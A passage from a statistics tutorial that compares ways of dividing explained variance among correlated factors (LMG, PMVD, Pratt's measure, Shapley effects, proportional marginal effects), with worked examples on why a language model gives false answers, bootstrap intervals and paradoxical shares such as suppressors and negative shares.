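| Unique contribution | 16.4% | 13.8% | 0% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LMG | 45.8% | 32.2% | 22.0% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative weights | 44.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PMVD | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
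| Pratt's measure | 66.3% | 33.7% | 0% | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Pratt's measure can fail inclusion because a factor with a nonzero coefficient may have a correlation of zero with the outcome.

All five methods rank the factors in the same order here. They differ mainly in how far ahead they place rarity and whether they assign any share to reasoning length. PMVD and Pratt's measure assign to rarity most of the share that LMG assigns to reasoning length. Leading wording's share stays between 26% and 34% under every method that divides all of R².

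Real data can show the same pattern. Grömping applied the methods to fertility in 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. Two of the five factors were related measures of schooling, the percentage of army recruits with more than basic education and the percentage who got the top mark in an army exam. LMG gave education 45.9% of R² and the exam 38.7%, and the relative weights method gave similar shares. PMVD gave them 64.0% and 23.5%, and Pratt's measure gave them 59.2% and 25.3%. These results differ much less than those from entering the factors in a single order, where the exam received 72.5% in one order and 2.6% in the reverse order.

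Errors in measuring a factor can matter more than the choice of method. If the analyst again has only page views that correlate 0.8 with true rarity, LMG assigns 29% to page views, 42% to leading wording and 29% to reasoning length. PMVD assigns them 25%, 49% and 25%. Leading wording now gets a larger share than rarity under both methods, and PMVD no longer assigns zero to reasoning length. Exclusion prevents a factor from getting credit only if its coefficient is zero in the regression the analyst runs, and the coefficient of reasoning length is not zero when page views stand in for rarity.

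### Matching the method to the question

A developer who wants to simplify a risk score should look at unique contributions, because each one measures the accuracy lost by dropping that input alone. Near-duplicate inputs can each look dispensable even when dropping all of them would reduce accuracy, so commonality analysis, which shows the overlap, is the better guide for dropping several inputs.

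Experts disagree about how to select a small set of predictors from a long list. Grömping thinks the best methods for this judge each factor given all the others, as PMVD tends to do. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, instead ranked the factors by LMG or related measures and added them to the regression in that order. In their simulations, this often predicted better than the lasso, a standard method that penalises coefficients and sets some of them to zero. The advantage was clearest when the factors formed highly correlated clusters. When the goal is prediction, researchers can choose between the methods by testing them on new questions.

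Grömping recommends LMG when the question is about possible causes and there is no agreed causal diagram. LMG tends to even out the shares, which she considers a sensible precaution when nobody knows which of the correlated factors is responsible. If there are too many factors for LMG, she suggests relative weights, though based on Chang and Chen's results, the analyst should first check for a strong common component. PMVD is the method to use when a factor with a zero coefficient must receive no share. Pratt's measure gives a similar answer with far less computing, provided no share is negative.

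A developer with only three factors can calculate everything in this section in a few seconds, and Grömping advises applying both LMG and PMVD and comparing them. In the invented dataset, the two methods differ by 28 percentage points for rarity and 22 for reasoning length, but by only 6 for leading wording. The choice of method therefore has little effect on the case for rewriting leading prompts, but it almost entirely determines the case for shortening the model's reasoning, which more calculations on the same data won't strengthen.

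## Handling yes/no outcomes, interactions and uncertainty

The divisions of R² so far use a falsehood rate for each question and assume that the factors' contributions add up. Safety tests often label each output only as true or false, or as safe or harmful. A factor may also matter only in combination with another, as when leading wording misleads a model about obscure facts but not about famous ones. An analyst can still average over the orders in which factors are entered, but needs a different measure of what each set of factors explains.

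A second invented case keeps the arithmetic short. Each fact is either rare or common, and each prompt is either leading or neutral.

| | Share of outputs | Chance of a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact, leading prompt | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rare fact, neutral prompt | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Common fact, leading prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Common fact, neutral prompt | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Leading wording raises the chance of a falsehood by 20 percentage points when the fact is rare and has no effect when the fact is common. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The two factors are also correlated, at 0.6, because most outputs involve both leading wording and a rare fact, or neither.

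### What replaces R²

Let Y be 1 for a false output and 0 for a true one, and let p be the chance of a falsehood given the two factors. The overall falsehood rate is 0.33, and the variance of a yes/no label with that average is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.2211. It has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] = 0.0561 + 0.1650

The factors explain the first part, the variance of the predicted probability. The second part is the uncertainty about individual outputs that remains even when the analyst knows p exactly. The factors therefore explain 0.0561 / 0.2211, or about a quarter, of the label's variance. A better model of the same two factors couldn't explain more, because the probabilities in the table are already exact.

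The other three quarters of the variance need not be pure chance. Suppose half of the rare, leading questions draw a falsehood 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average is still 0.6, but these stable differences between questions make up 0.036 of the 0.165 left unexplained, and some unmeasured factor might explain them. If a developer asks every question ten times and analyses each question's rate of falsehoods, much of the chance variation averages out and the same two factors explain 53% of the variance. Two studies of the same model could thus report an R² of 25% and 53% only because one collected more answers per question, so each study should state how many it collected.

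Logistic regression, the usual regression for yes/no outcomes, has its own measure of fit. It writes the log-odds of a falsehood, ln(p / (1 − p)), as a weighted sum of the factors. Its deviance is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the regression gave to the labels that occurred. A false output adds 1.0 to the deviance if the regression gave a falsehood a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.1. The substitute for R² is

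R² = 1 − (deviance with the factors / deviance without them)

This is one of several pseudo-R² measures. *VIM*, a function in the statistical software R, uses it to calculate LMG and PMVD shares for logistic regressions. In the invented case, it equals 0.203 for rarity alone, 0.107 for wording alone and 0.213 for both with their interaction.

### Probability and log-odds

An analyst could also divide the variance of the log-odds. These three choices give slightly different shares when the analyst averages over both orders of entry, as in LMG:

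| Quantity divided | Rarity | Leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the probability | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Explained deviance | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Variance of the log-odds | 74.2% | 25.8% |

Log-odds stretch differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. With a neutral prompt, rarity raises the chance of a falsehood from 0.1 to 0.4, and leading wording then raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. The first step is 1.5 times as large as the second in probability but 2.2 times as large in log-odds, so rarity gets a larger share of the blame on the log-odds scale.

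The scale can also determine whether there is an interaction. Suppose that two independent factors each multiply the odds of a harmful answer by 11, so that the chance is 1% with neither, 10% with either one and 55% with both. The two effects add up in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. In probability, adding them would give only 19% with both factors present, instead of 55%, and the interaction accounts for 18% of the variance if the four combinations are equally common.

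The probability scale is the natural choice for a developer who wants fewer bad outputs, because a rise in their probability from 50% to 60% adds far more of them than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Log-odds are more useful when a tenfold increase in a rare harm matters in itself.

Turning a score into a label can also create interactions. In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) add three independent inputs and label the result a failure if the sum exceeds a threshold. The inputs interact in their effect on the label but not on the sum, and the three-way interaction grows as failures become very rare or very common. A developer who labels answers unsafe above some harmfulness score should therefore expect each cause's share of the blame to differ between the score and the label.

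### Sobol' indices under correlation

Sobol' indices don't require the factors' effects to be additive. A factor's first-order index is the fraction of Var(p) removed by learning that factor, and its total index is the fraction that remains when only that factor is unknown. The table compares the correlated case with one in which the four combinations are equally common, which makes the factors independent.

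| | First-order, independent | Total, independent | First-order, correlated | Total, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 88.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 48.5% |
| Leading wording | 5.6% | 11.1% | 51.5% | 5.7% |
| Sum | 94.4% | 105.6% | 145.8% | 54.2% |

When the factors are independent, the first-order indices sum to 94.4%, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 5.6%. The total indices sum to 105.6% because each includes the whole interaction. An analyst can therefore divide the variance into two separate effects and one joint effect.

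This decomposition fails when the causes are correlated. The two first-order indices then overlap so much that the interaction would have to be −45.8% for all three to sum to 100%, while the total indices sum to only about half of the variance.

Some statisticians have extended the division into separate and joint effects to correlated inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, object that an input can then have negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function ignores. The extension also fails if some combinations of inputs never occur. In their example, the function gives a sea turtle's weight, and its inputs include whether the turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs, which are never both true.

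### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur argue for Shapley effects instead, which avoid both problems. The value of a set of factors A is the fraction of the variance that the set explains by itself:

v(A) = Var(E[p | factors in A]) / Var(p)

The Shapley effects come from the LMG average over orders, with v in place of R². (SHAP, a popular tool for explaining single predictions, applies the same averaging to a different quantity.) In the invented case, rarity explains 0.0529 alone, wording explains 0.0289 alone and both explain 0.0561, which gives:

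- Rarity: ½ × [0.0529 + (0.0561 − 0.0289)] / 0.0561 = 71.4%
- Leading wording: ½ × [0.0289 + (0.0561 − 0.0529)] / 0.0561 = 28.6%

These are shares of the variance of the probability. As shares of the label's total variance, they are 18.1% and 7.3%, with 74.6% left unexplained.

With two factors, a Shapley effect is halfway between the first-order and total Sobol' indices. With more factors, it can lie outside the range between them. Iooss and Prieur give the example Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where each input has variance 1 and X₁ and X₃ are correlated. The Shapley effect of X₃ exceeds both of its Sobol' indices when that correlation is between about 0.65 and 0.77.

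A Shapley effect doesn't distinguish credit for an interaction from credit for a correlation. Repeating the calculation with independent factors is a simple way to see how much credit comes from correlation. Here, that lowers the wording's share from 28.6% to 8.3%, so most of its original share comes from its correlation with rarity.

Shapley effects also have a practical advantage over LMG. Owen and Prieur show that these effects stay the same when an analyst replaces a factor with an invertible transformation of it. In principle, page views and their logarithm therefore give the same Shapley effects, but LMG shares would change because a linear regression fits the two differently.

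### Proportional marginal effects

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extend PMVD's approach to nonlinear functions. Their proportional marginal effects, or PME, give no credit to a factor that the function doesn't use. The calculation starts with all the factors and removes them one at a time, charging each with the explained variance lost at its removal. An order's weight is proportional to

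L = Π 1 / (loss from all the factors removed so far)

with one term for each step. Orders that begin with the least costly removals therefore get the most weight.

| Order of removal | Loss charged to rarity | Loss charged to wording | PME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, then rarity | 0.0529 | 0.0032 | 89.5% |
| Rarity, then wording | 0.0272 | 0.0289 | 10.5% |

The weighted averages are 0.0502 for rarity and 0.0059 for wording, or 89.5% and 10.5% of the explained variance. Weighting both orders equally would produce the Shapley effects again.

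In this case, the PME would be exactly the same if the factors were independent, while rarity's Shapley effect would rise from 71.4% to 91.7%. Herin and colleagues also found that the PME didn't depend on the correlation in an example with two correlated inputs and an interaction, though they acknowledge that their tests were limited. The PME still depend on the scale, and rarity's share rises to 93.8% for the log-odds.

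Shapley effects and PME can rank factors differently. Herin and colleagues applied both to a simulated robot arm with four segments, using 2,000 observations of the segments' lengths and angles. Both ranked the first segment's length highest and the fourth segment's length lowest, but the third segment's length ranked fourth by Shapley effects (9.0%) and seventh by PME (4.2%).

PME suit a developer who wants to know how much wording adds to a prediction that already uses rarity. Shapley effects are a better summary when the developer doesn't know which of two correlated factors is responsible, for the same reason Grömping prefers LMG in that situation.

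### The cost of estimation

The invented case needs only four averages because both factors have two values. With continuous factors, the analyst has to estimate how well each of the 2ᵈ subsets of d factors predicts the outcome. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) describes a recursion that computes PMVD from these subset values alone, and Herin and colleagues use a similar one for PME. The analyst therefore doesn't have to go through all d! orders of the factors, even though both methods give each order its own weight. For ten factors, the recursion uses 1,024 subset values instead of 3,628,800 orders.

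For Shapley effects, the analyst can also take a random sample of orders. Iooss and Prieur describe a version that uses few evaluations of the function. At each step, it draws one set of values for the known factors and three sets for the rest. With ten factors, this takes 27 evaluations per order, or 270,000 for 10,000 orders. A computer can evaluate a fitted regression that many times almost instantly, but asking a language model 270,000 questions and judging the answers is expensive.

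*Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (Broto, Bachoc and Depecker, 2018) instead proposes estimating a value for each subset of factors once and reusing it for every factor. In the paper's tests, this was more accurate than sampling orderings of the factors. The paper recommends dividing evaluations equally among subset sizes. With ten factors, there are 10 subsets of one factor and 252 of five, so each single factor gets about 25 times as many evaluations as each group of five.

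Analysts usually save evaluations by fitting a fast approximation and analysing that instead. Iooss and Prieur tested this on a standard function with three inputs. An approximation built from 200 evaluations predicted 98% of the function's variance and gave satisfactory Shapley effects. With 100 evaluations it predicted 88%, and with 50 it predicted 78%, and the Shapley effects quickly became less precise. A predictor of falsehoods that fits this poorly would be a weak basis for assigning blame, and averaging over more orderings of the inputs would not fix that.

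### Nearest neighbours and rare failures

Developers often have only a table of past outputs and can't generate new ones with chosen characteristics. Broto and colleagues introduced a nearest-neighbour method for this case. To estimate how uncertain the outcome remains when rarity and wording are known, the analyst finds the outputs closest to each one in those two factors and measures how much their outcomes differ. The method doesn't need a formula for how the factors vary together, and in the researchers' tests it was about as accurate as methods that had one.

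The nearest-neighbour method works less well with many factors, because even the nearest output may not be very close. Il Idrissi and colleagues used it on a simulated river with six inputs, where 0.45% of 200,000 simulated years had a flood. It attributed 24.3% of the variance in the flood label to the flow rate and 22.6% to the riverbed's friction. It also attributed about 12% to the length of the river stretch, although that length varied only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres, which changes the water's depth by at most 0.12% in their formula.

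They attribute such shares to interactions, but estimation error seems a likelier explanation for the share given to the river's length. Neighbours that should differ only in length also differ somewhat in flow and friction, and the method attributes the effects of those differences to length. The researchers got nearly the same shares when they repeated the whole procedure 300 times, but this error would affect every run, so repetition wouldn't reveal it.

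*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for failure labels typically handle fewer than ten inputs. Rare failures also require large samples. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% takes around 100,000 outputs, and dividing the variance among the inputs takes more.

Their solution uses only the failures. It relies on the fact that a set of factors explains more of the label's variance the more its distribution among failures differs from its distribution overall:

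Var(E[Y | factors in A]) / Var(Y) = [m / (1 − m)] × Var(density among failures / density overall)

where m is the failure rate. In the invented case, 50% of all outputs but 84.8% of the false ones concern rare facts. The ratios are 1.70 for rare facts and 0.30 for common ones, with a variance of 0.486, and 0.4925 × 0.486 = 0.239, the same as 0.0529 / 0.2211. The term m / (1 − m) is the same for every set of factors, so it cancels out of the relative shares. A developer with a few thousand known harmful outputs and a good picture of ordinary prompts could therefore estimate the shares without labelling millions of harmless answers.

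### Repeated questions and several models

Ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because anything unusual about the question affects them all. Answers from one language model likewise share its habits. A regression can represent both with random effects:

log-odds of a falsehood = α + β₁ × rarity + β₂ × wording + u(question) + w(model)

Here u is how far a question departs from what its rarity and wording predict, and w is how far a model departs from the average model. The analyst assumes that u and w vary around zero and estimates how much each varies, rather than estimating a separate constant for every question. This keeps rarity in the analysis, which would be impossible if the analyst compared only answers to the same question.

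The drawback is that this assumes u is unrelated to the factors. If questions about rare facts are also harder for some unmeasured reason, the regression attributes that difficulty to rarity. With only three or four language models, the estimated variance of w is very imprecise, so it is usually better to give each model its own constant.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a related method for test scores. It draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) around the model's overall rate, so the number of correct answers in a task follows a beta-binomial distribution. The resulting interval for the overall rate is wider and reflects the uncertainty better than one that assumes every answer is independent.

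### Bootstrapping by question

The standard error of a share rarely has a convenient formula, so analysts use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recalculate the shares, and repeat this thousands of times. For each share, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval.

Each draw should take whole questions, with all their answers, paraphrases and models, rather than single outputs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups because treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. Suppose the invented case has 200 questions with ten answers each, and the stable differences between questions described earlier. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives the falsehood rate a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, but the correct figure is 2.3.

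*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this correction, which adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group. The standard error does not change if the scores in a group are unrelated, and the whole group counts as one observation if they are identical. The formula applies to average scores, so standard errors for shares still need the bootstrap.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) drew 20,000 bootstrap samples in one analysis, keeping all versions of a task together. But there were only 29 original tasks, and drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't make up for having few tasks.

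The ordinary bootstrap is awkward with nearest-neighbour estimates, because a question drawn twice becomes its own nearest neighbour. Herin and colleagues instead recalculated the robot arm's shares on 100 random selections of 80% of the data. This avoids duplicates, but the selections overlap so much that the intervals are too narrow. For a simple average, they would be about half as wide as they should be.

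### How much the shares vary

In the invented case, with one answer to each question, a large-sample approximation gives these 95% intervals for rarity's Shapley effect of 71%:

| Number of questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 64% to 79% |

About 91% of the sampling variance comes from the 20% of outputs that have one factor without the other. With 100 questions, there are only about 20 such outputs, so a few unusual answers can change the shares a lot.

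The stability of the estimated shares also depends on the method of division. In Grömping's simulation, with samples of 100 and 1,000 observations, PMVD was less stable than LMG when the factors were positively correlated, especially if their coefficients were similar. LMG usually varied most when the correlations were close to zero. PMVD was more stable in some other settings, but typically by a much smaller margin, so she considers LMG preferable for stability.

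PMVD tends to put large and small shares further apart, but this doesn't necessarily make their ranking more certain. Grömping reports that it hasn't produced more statistically significant differences in practice, because the estimates also vary more.

Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow. In further simulations that Grömping mentions but doesn't present, LMG intervals had error rates up to about twice the nominal level in some situations, so a 95% interval could miss the true share about 10% of the time. Coleman cites her work as finding the intervals too wide, but her 2007 paper reports the opposite.

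One possible improvement is the BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) combines it with resampling by item. According to Coleman, Grömping recommends BCa for importance shares but didn't test it because it took too long to run.

An interval that lies above zero is weak evidence that a factor matters. Adding a factor to an ordinary regression never lowers R² in the sample, so even random numbers receive a positive LMG share. With 100 questions, a column of random numbers explains about 1% of the variance on average. Analysts can repeatedly shuffle a factor's values among the questions, recalculate its share each time, and check whether the real share is clearly larger than the shuffled ones.

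### Reporting an uncertain ranking

A list of factors in order of importance doesn't show how easily the order could change. Giving each factor's share with its interval, and the percentage of bootstrap samples in which it ranked first, is more informative. With 100 questions in the invented case, rarity would rank above leading wording in about 95% of bootstrap samples.

To compare two factors, the analyst should calculate the difference between their shares in each bootstrap sample and report an interval for that difference. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is unreliable, because the shares have a fixed sum and one tends to rise when the other falls. Here the difference is 43 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to 92. Rarity probably has the larger share, but 100 questions are too few to be confident. If the differences between several factors could easily be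 zero, it is better to report them as a tied group than to rank them.

The bootstrap percentages apply to one method on one scale. With enough observations, the robot arm's third segment could rank fourth by Shapley effects and seventh by PME in nearly every sample. An analyst who reports only one of these results should name the method beside the ranking and explain why that method suits the decision.

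## Recognising paradoxical shares

A share can have a narrow confidence interval and still look absurd. Standard methods sometimes assign a share to a factor that does nothing, assign none to the root cause of an error, or produce a negative share. These results follow correctly from each method's rules, so more data won't remove them. The small cases below use exact correlations, so sampling error can't explain the results.

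### Credit for a factor that does nothing

Suppose an outcome simply equals one factor, Y = X₁, and a second factor, X₂, has a correlation of ρ with the first. X₂ explains ρ² of the variance if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley effect is

½ × (ρ² + 0) = ρ²/2

Herin and colleagues call this "Shapley's joke". The idle factor's 32% share at a correlation of 0.8, given earlier, is an example, and that share approaches half as the correlation approaches 1.

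An idle factor's credit comes entirely from the factor it is correlated with. In another of Herin and colleagues' examples, Y is the sum of two independent factors, X₁ and X₂, and a third, idle factor is outside the formula but correlated with X₁ only. If that correlation is 0.8, the Shapley effects are 34% for X₁, 50% for X₂ and 16% for the idle factor. In half of the orders in which the factors can be added, the idle factor comes before X₁ and gets credit for the information it provides about X₁.

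An input's share is paradoxical when its total Sobol' index is zero but its first-order index is above zero. Iooss and Prieur explain that a total index of zero means the output can be written as a function of the other inputs alone, so the input can only be informative through its correlation with them. In a linear regression, the equivalent sign is a zero coefficient but a clear correlation with the outcome, as with reasoning length in the invented dataset.

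A very small Shapley effect is easier to interpret than a large one. Iooss and Prieur say that an input with an effect close to zero contributes little through interactions or correlations, so an analyst can ignore it. An input's total index is its gain when it enters last, which has a weight of 1/d in the average that defines its Shapley effect, where d is the number of inputs. No gain is negative, so the total index is at most d times the Shapley effect. For three inputs, a Shapley effect of 1% limits the total index to 3%. Herin and colleagues correctly object that Shapley effects can't find every input that is safe to ignore, because the idle factor above would look important.

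PMVD and its nonlinear counterpart, PME, assign the idle factor a share of zero. Herin and colleagues recommend reading PME alongside Shapley effects. If an input has a PME of zero and a positive Shapley effect, the formula does not use that input, but the input carries information about one that the formula does use.

### No credit for the root cause

A zero share can be just as misleading. In the earlier case, rarity affects the falsehood rate only through reasoning length. Rarity and length have a correlation of 0.8, and their coefficients are 0 and 0.6. Together, the two factors explain 0.36 of the variance in the falsehood rate.

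| | Rarity | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance when entered first | 0.2304 | 0.36 |
| Gain when entered second | 0 | 0.1296 |
| LMG share | 32% | 68% |
| PMVD share | 0% | 100% |

PMVD gives rarity a share of zero, although rarity starts the process. LMG gives it 32%, the same share that the idle factor received in Shapley's joke at the same correlation. The two cases have the same correlations and coefficients, and differ only in variable names and error variance, so no calculation on these numbers can distinguish a root cause from an idle factor.

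The data alone therefore do not reveal a paradoxical share. An analyst should distrust a zero share for any factor that comes before the others in time, as rarity does here. One remedy is to build a known causal structure into the calculation by restricting which combinations of factors count, as Huettner and Sunder (2012) mention in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*. With only two factors, this means entering rarity first, which gives rarity 64% and length 36%.

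The same rule works in the opposite case, where rarity has the coefficient of 0.6 and length has no effect. Rarity is entered first and gets 100%, and length gets 0%. Neither LMG nor PMVD gives the order-based answer in both cases. But the rule needs an order that the analyst can defend.

### The dispute over exclusion

Feldman and Grömping disagree mainly about whether a zero coefficient should always mean a zero share. In *A Theory of Attribution*, Feldman (2007) complains that LMG can make a factor look important only because it is correlated with factors in the true model. Feldman treats an order's weight as the probability that the order ranks the factors correctly by importance. If exactly one factor adds nothing when it enters last, Feldman's exclusion axiom gives weight only to the orders in which that factor enters last, so its share is zero.

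Feldman also proves that only two ways of weighting the orders, those of LMG and PMVD, satisfy a few general conditions. One condition is that adding a factor that has no joint effects with the rest must not change the probabilities of the orders among the others. Adding the exclusion axiom selects PMVD. Adding a strong version of inclusion selects LMG; it requires that a factor that adds something in any order also add something in an order with positive weight. The choice between the methods therefore depends on which axiom is right, which the theorem doesn't settle.

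Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction, since a factor with a zero coefficient adds nothing useful when all the others are available. She rejects it for causal questions because such a factor may influence the outcome through the others, as her two causal diagrams illustrate. She therefore prefers LMG for causal questions and sees its more even shares as a precaution.

Huettner and Sunder add their own objection that PMVD can lower a factor's share even when its gains are at least as large as before. Suppose that in two tests, rarity explains 0.3 of the variance by itself and adds 0.1 after leading wording. Leading wording by itself explains 0.3 in the first test and 0.4 in the second, so the totals are 0.4 and 0.5. LMG gives rarity a share of 0.2 in both tests. PMVD gives it 0.2 in the first and 0.17 in the second, although rarity's gains are the same.

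Feldman's argument is convincing when the goal is to explain the regression equation itself, as with a risk score, but much weaker for the causes of false answers, for the reason Grömping gives. Grömping's precaution is also limited, because although LMG assigns rarity 32% rather than nothing in the mediated case, that is only half of rarity's share when it enters first, and LMG assigns the same 32% to a factor with no effect at all. Huettner and Sunder, who favour LMG, acknowledge that it doesn't identify causal mechanisms.

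### Suppressors

A factor can be unrelated to the outcome and still improve a prediction. *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression* (Shieh, 2006) traces the discussion of such factors, called suppressors, to a 1941 work by Horst.

Suppose an analyst measures leading wording by counting loaded phrases. The count has a correlation of 0.5 with the falsehood rate. It also has a correlation of 0.6 with prompt length, because long prompts contain more phrases of every kind, while prompt length has no correlation with the falsehood rate. The count alone explains 0.25 of the variance. Adding prompt length raises this to 0.39, and the regression is

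falsehood rate = 0.78 × phrase count − 0.47 × prompt length + error

The regression subtracts the part of the count that reflects length. The remainder has 64% of the count's variance but the same covariance with the falsehood rate, so it explains 0.25 / 0.64 = 0.39 of the variance in that rate.

| | Phrase count | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance when entered first | 0.25 | 0 |
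| Gain when entered second | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| LMG share | 82% | 18% |
| PMVD share | 74% | 26% |
| Pratt's measure | 100% | 0% |

The unique contributions add to 0.53, more than the total R², so the common part in commonality analysis is −0.14. The minus sign means each factor explains more when the other is present.

The exclusion property doesn't prevent the suppressor from getting credit, because its coefficient isn't zero. PMVD gives it more credit than LMG does. Pratt's measure gives it none, because the suppressor has zero correlation with the outcome.

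An R² larger than the sum of the two factors' squared correlations with the outcome is a clear sign of suppression between them. This is the two-factor form of Velicer's 1978 definition. Under Conger's 1974 definition, suppression occurs when a factor's standardised coefficient is larger in absolute value than its correlation with the outcome. Shieh shows that Conger's definition covers every case that Velicer's does, and more. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) lists further signs, including a negative piece of explained variance and a large coefficient for a factor with little or no correlation with the outcome.

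Nazifi and Fadishei simulated an extreme case of suppression, in which two factors had correlations of 0.07 and 0.065 with the outcome and −0.981 with each other. Each explained less than half a percent of the variance by itself, but together they explained 49%. An analyst who kept only factors with a noticeable correlation with the outcome would have discarded both. Shieh warns that forward selection, backward elimination and stepwise regression can all miss suppression, because their statistical test for keeping or dropping a factor does not match the conditions under which suppression occurs. When there are few factors, calculating R² for every subset is safer.

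How to treat the suppressor depends on why it helps. If prompt length only contaminates the phrase count, the analyst can subtract the part of the count that length predicts. The corrected count then explains 0.39 of the variance by itself, and prompt length no longer needs a share. But longer prompts might also reduce falsehoods by supplying more detail, while increasing them by containing more loaded phrases. The direct effect of length would be −0.47 and its effect through the phrases would be 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.47, so they would cancel. Both explanations produce the same correlations, but under the second, correcting the count and dropping prompt length would hide a real influence.

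### Shares below zero

Pratt's measure gave the suppressor exactly zero, but it can also give a factor a negative share, even when all the correlations are positive. Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur*, describes first telling a colleague that suppression needed correlations of inconsistent sign, and then finding out that this was wrong. Allison's counterexample has two factors with correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other. The coefficients are

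β₁ = (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.4375

β₂ = (0.20 − 0.60 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.60²) = −0.0625

Based on the first factor alone, the expected correlation between the second factor and the outcome is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.20, so the second coefficient must be negative. Allison notes that this is likely when two factors are strongly correlated with each other but one is much more strongly correlated with the outcome than the other.

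| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient × correlation with the outcome | 0.175 | −0.0125 |
| Pratt's measure | 108% | −8% |
| LMG | 87% | 13% |
| PMVD | 98% | 2% |

The second factor's share under Pratt's measure is negative because its squared coefficient, 0.0039, is too small to offset its half of the mixed term, −0.0164.

The test for suppression based on R² doesn't detect this case because R² is 0.1625, which is less than the sum of the squared correlations, 0.20, and the common part is positive. An analyst who uses Pratt's measure should therefore also check whether any factor's coefficient and correlation have opposite signs.

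A factor can have a negative share even if it makes false answers more common. Suppose that two factors both raise the falsehood rate, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1, and that the correlation between them is −0.5. Questions with a high value of the second factor then tend to have a low value of the first, so the second factor's correlation with the falsehood rate is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, and its Pratt share is −7%. A developer who concluded that the second factor was protective and increased it would get more false answers.

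Grömping (2015) observes that people who want to divide R² typically expect non-negative parts. Switching to LMG or PMVD satisfies that expectation but hides the negative sign that prompted the question. Showing the terms separately is more informative. In Allison's example, the factors' own terms are 0.191 and 0.004, and the mixed term is −0.033. These values show that almost all of the explained variance belongs to the first factor and that the correlation slightly reduces the total.

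### One cause measured several times

The number of columns in the table can also change the shares. If rarity and reasoning length are perfectly correlated in a test, each predicts the falsehood rate equally well, and LMG gives each of them half. Suppose the analyst then adds a second measure of rarity, such as a phrase count alongside page views, which is perfectly correlated with the other two columns. The new column adds no information, but LMG now gives each of the three columns a third, so the total for rarity rises from a half to two thirds.

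Equal shares for perfect copies are reasonable. Owen and Prieur consider the function 10⁶X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is always a million times X₂. Nearly all of the output seems to come from X₁, but the Shapley effects are equal because either input alone determines the output. Problems arise when an analyst adds up the shares of several copies and treats the total as the importance of one cause.

Duplication affects the total only if the cause overlaps with other factors. If two independent causes each explain half of the explained variance, measuring one of them twice leaves it with two quarters. In the invented dataset, where the factors are correlated, an exact copy of rarity has these effects on the LMG shares:

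| | Rarity measured once | Rarity measured twice | Twice, but grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity, total | 45.8% | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| Leading wording | 32.2% | 27.0% | 32.2% |
| Reasoning length | 22.0% | 15.6% | 22.0% |

The sign of a paradoxical share is that it changes while R² stays the same. An analyst can test for this by dropping one of two similar columns and recalculating the shares and R². Columns with very high variance inflation factors are likely candidates.

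Feldman argues for PMVD on the grounds that it is less vulnerable than the Shapley value to a related problem in accounting. When a company allocates shared costs by the Shapley value, its departments may be able to lower their bills by redefining their cost centres. Similarly, a company that supplied the training data could reduce its share of the blame for false answers by proposing five measures of wording and only one of rarity.

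PMVD has its own difficulty with near-copies. Exclusion doesn't determine the shares of exact duplicates. Each adds nothing after the other, even if the pair explains a great deal, and Feldman doesn't require a zero share when two or more factors are in this position. If the columns are only nearly identical, the division depends on their coefficients, and collinearity makes those coefficients the hardest to estimate. Under Herin and colleagues' formulas, two almost identical inputs with coefficients of 3 and 1 get nearly equal Shapley effects, but PME divides their joint share 9 to 1.

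The Owen value, which Huettner and Sunder recommend, avoids the double counting by grouping related columns in advance. It averages the same gains in R² as LMG but uses only the orders in which the members of each group enter one directly after another. Suppose A and A′ are two measures of rarity, B is reasoning length, and all three are identical. Grouping A with A′ leaves four of the six orders:

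| Order of entry | Gain for A | Gain for A′ | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, A′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

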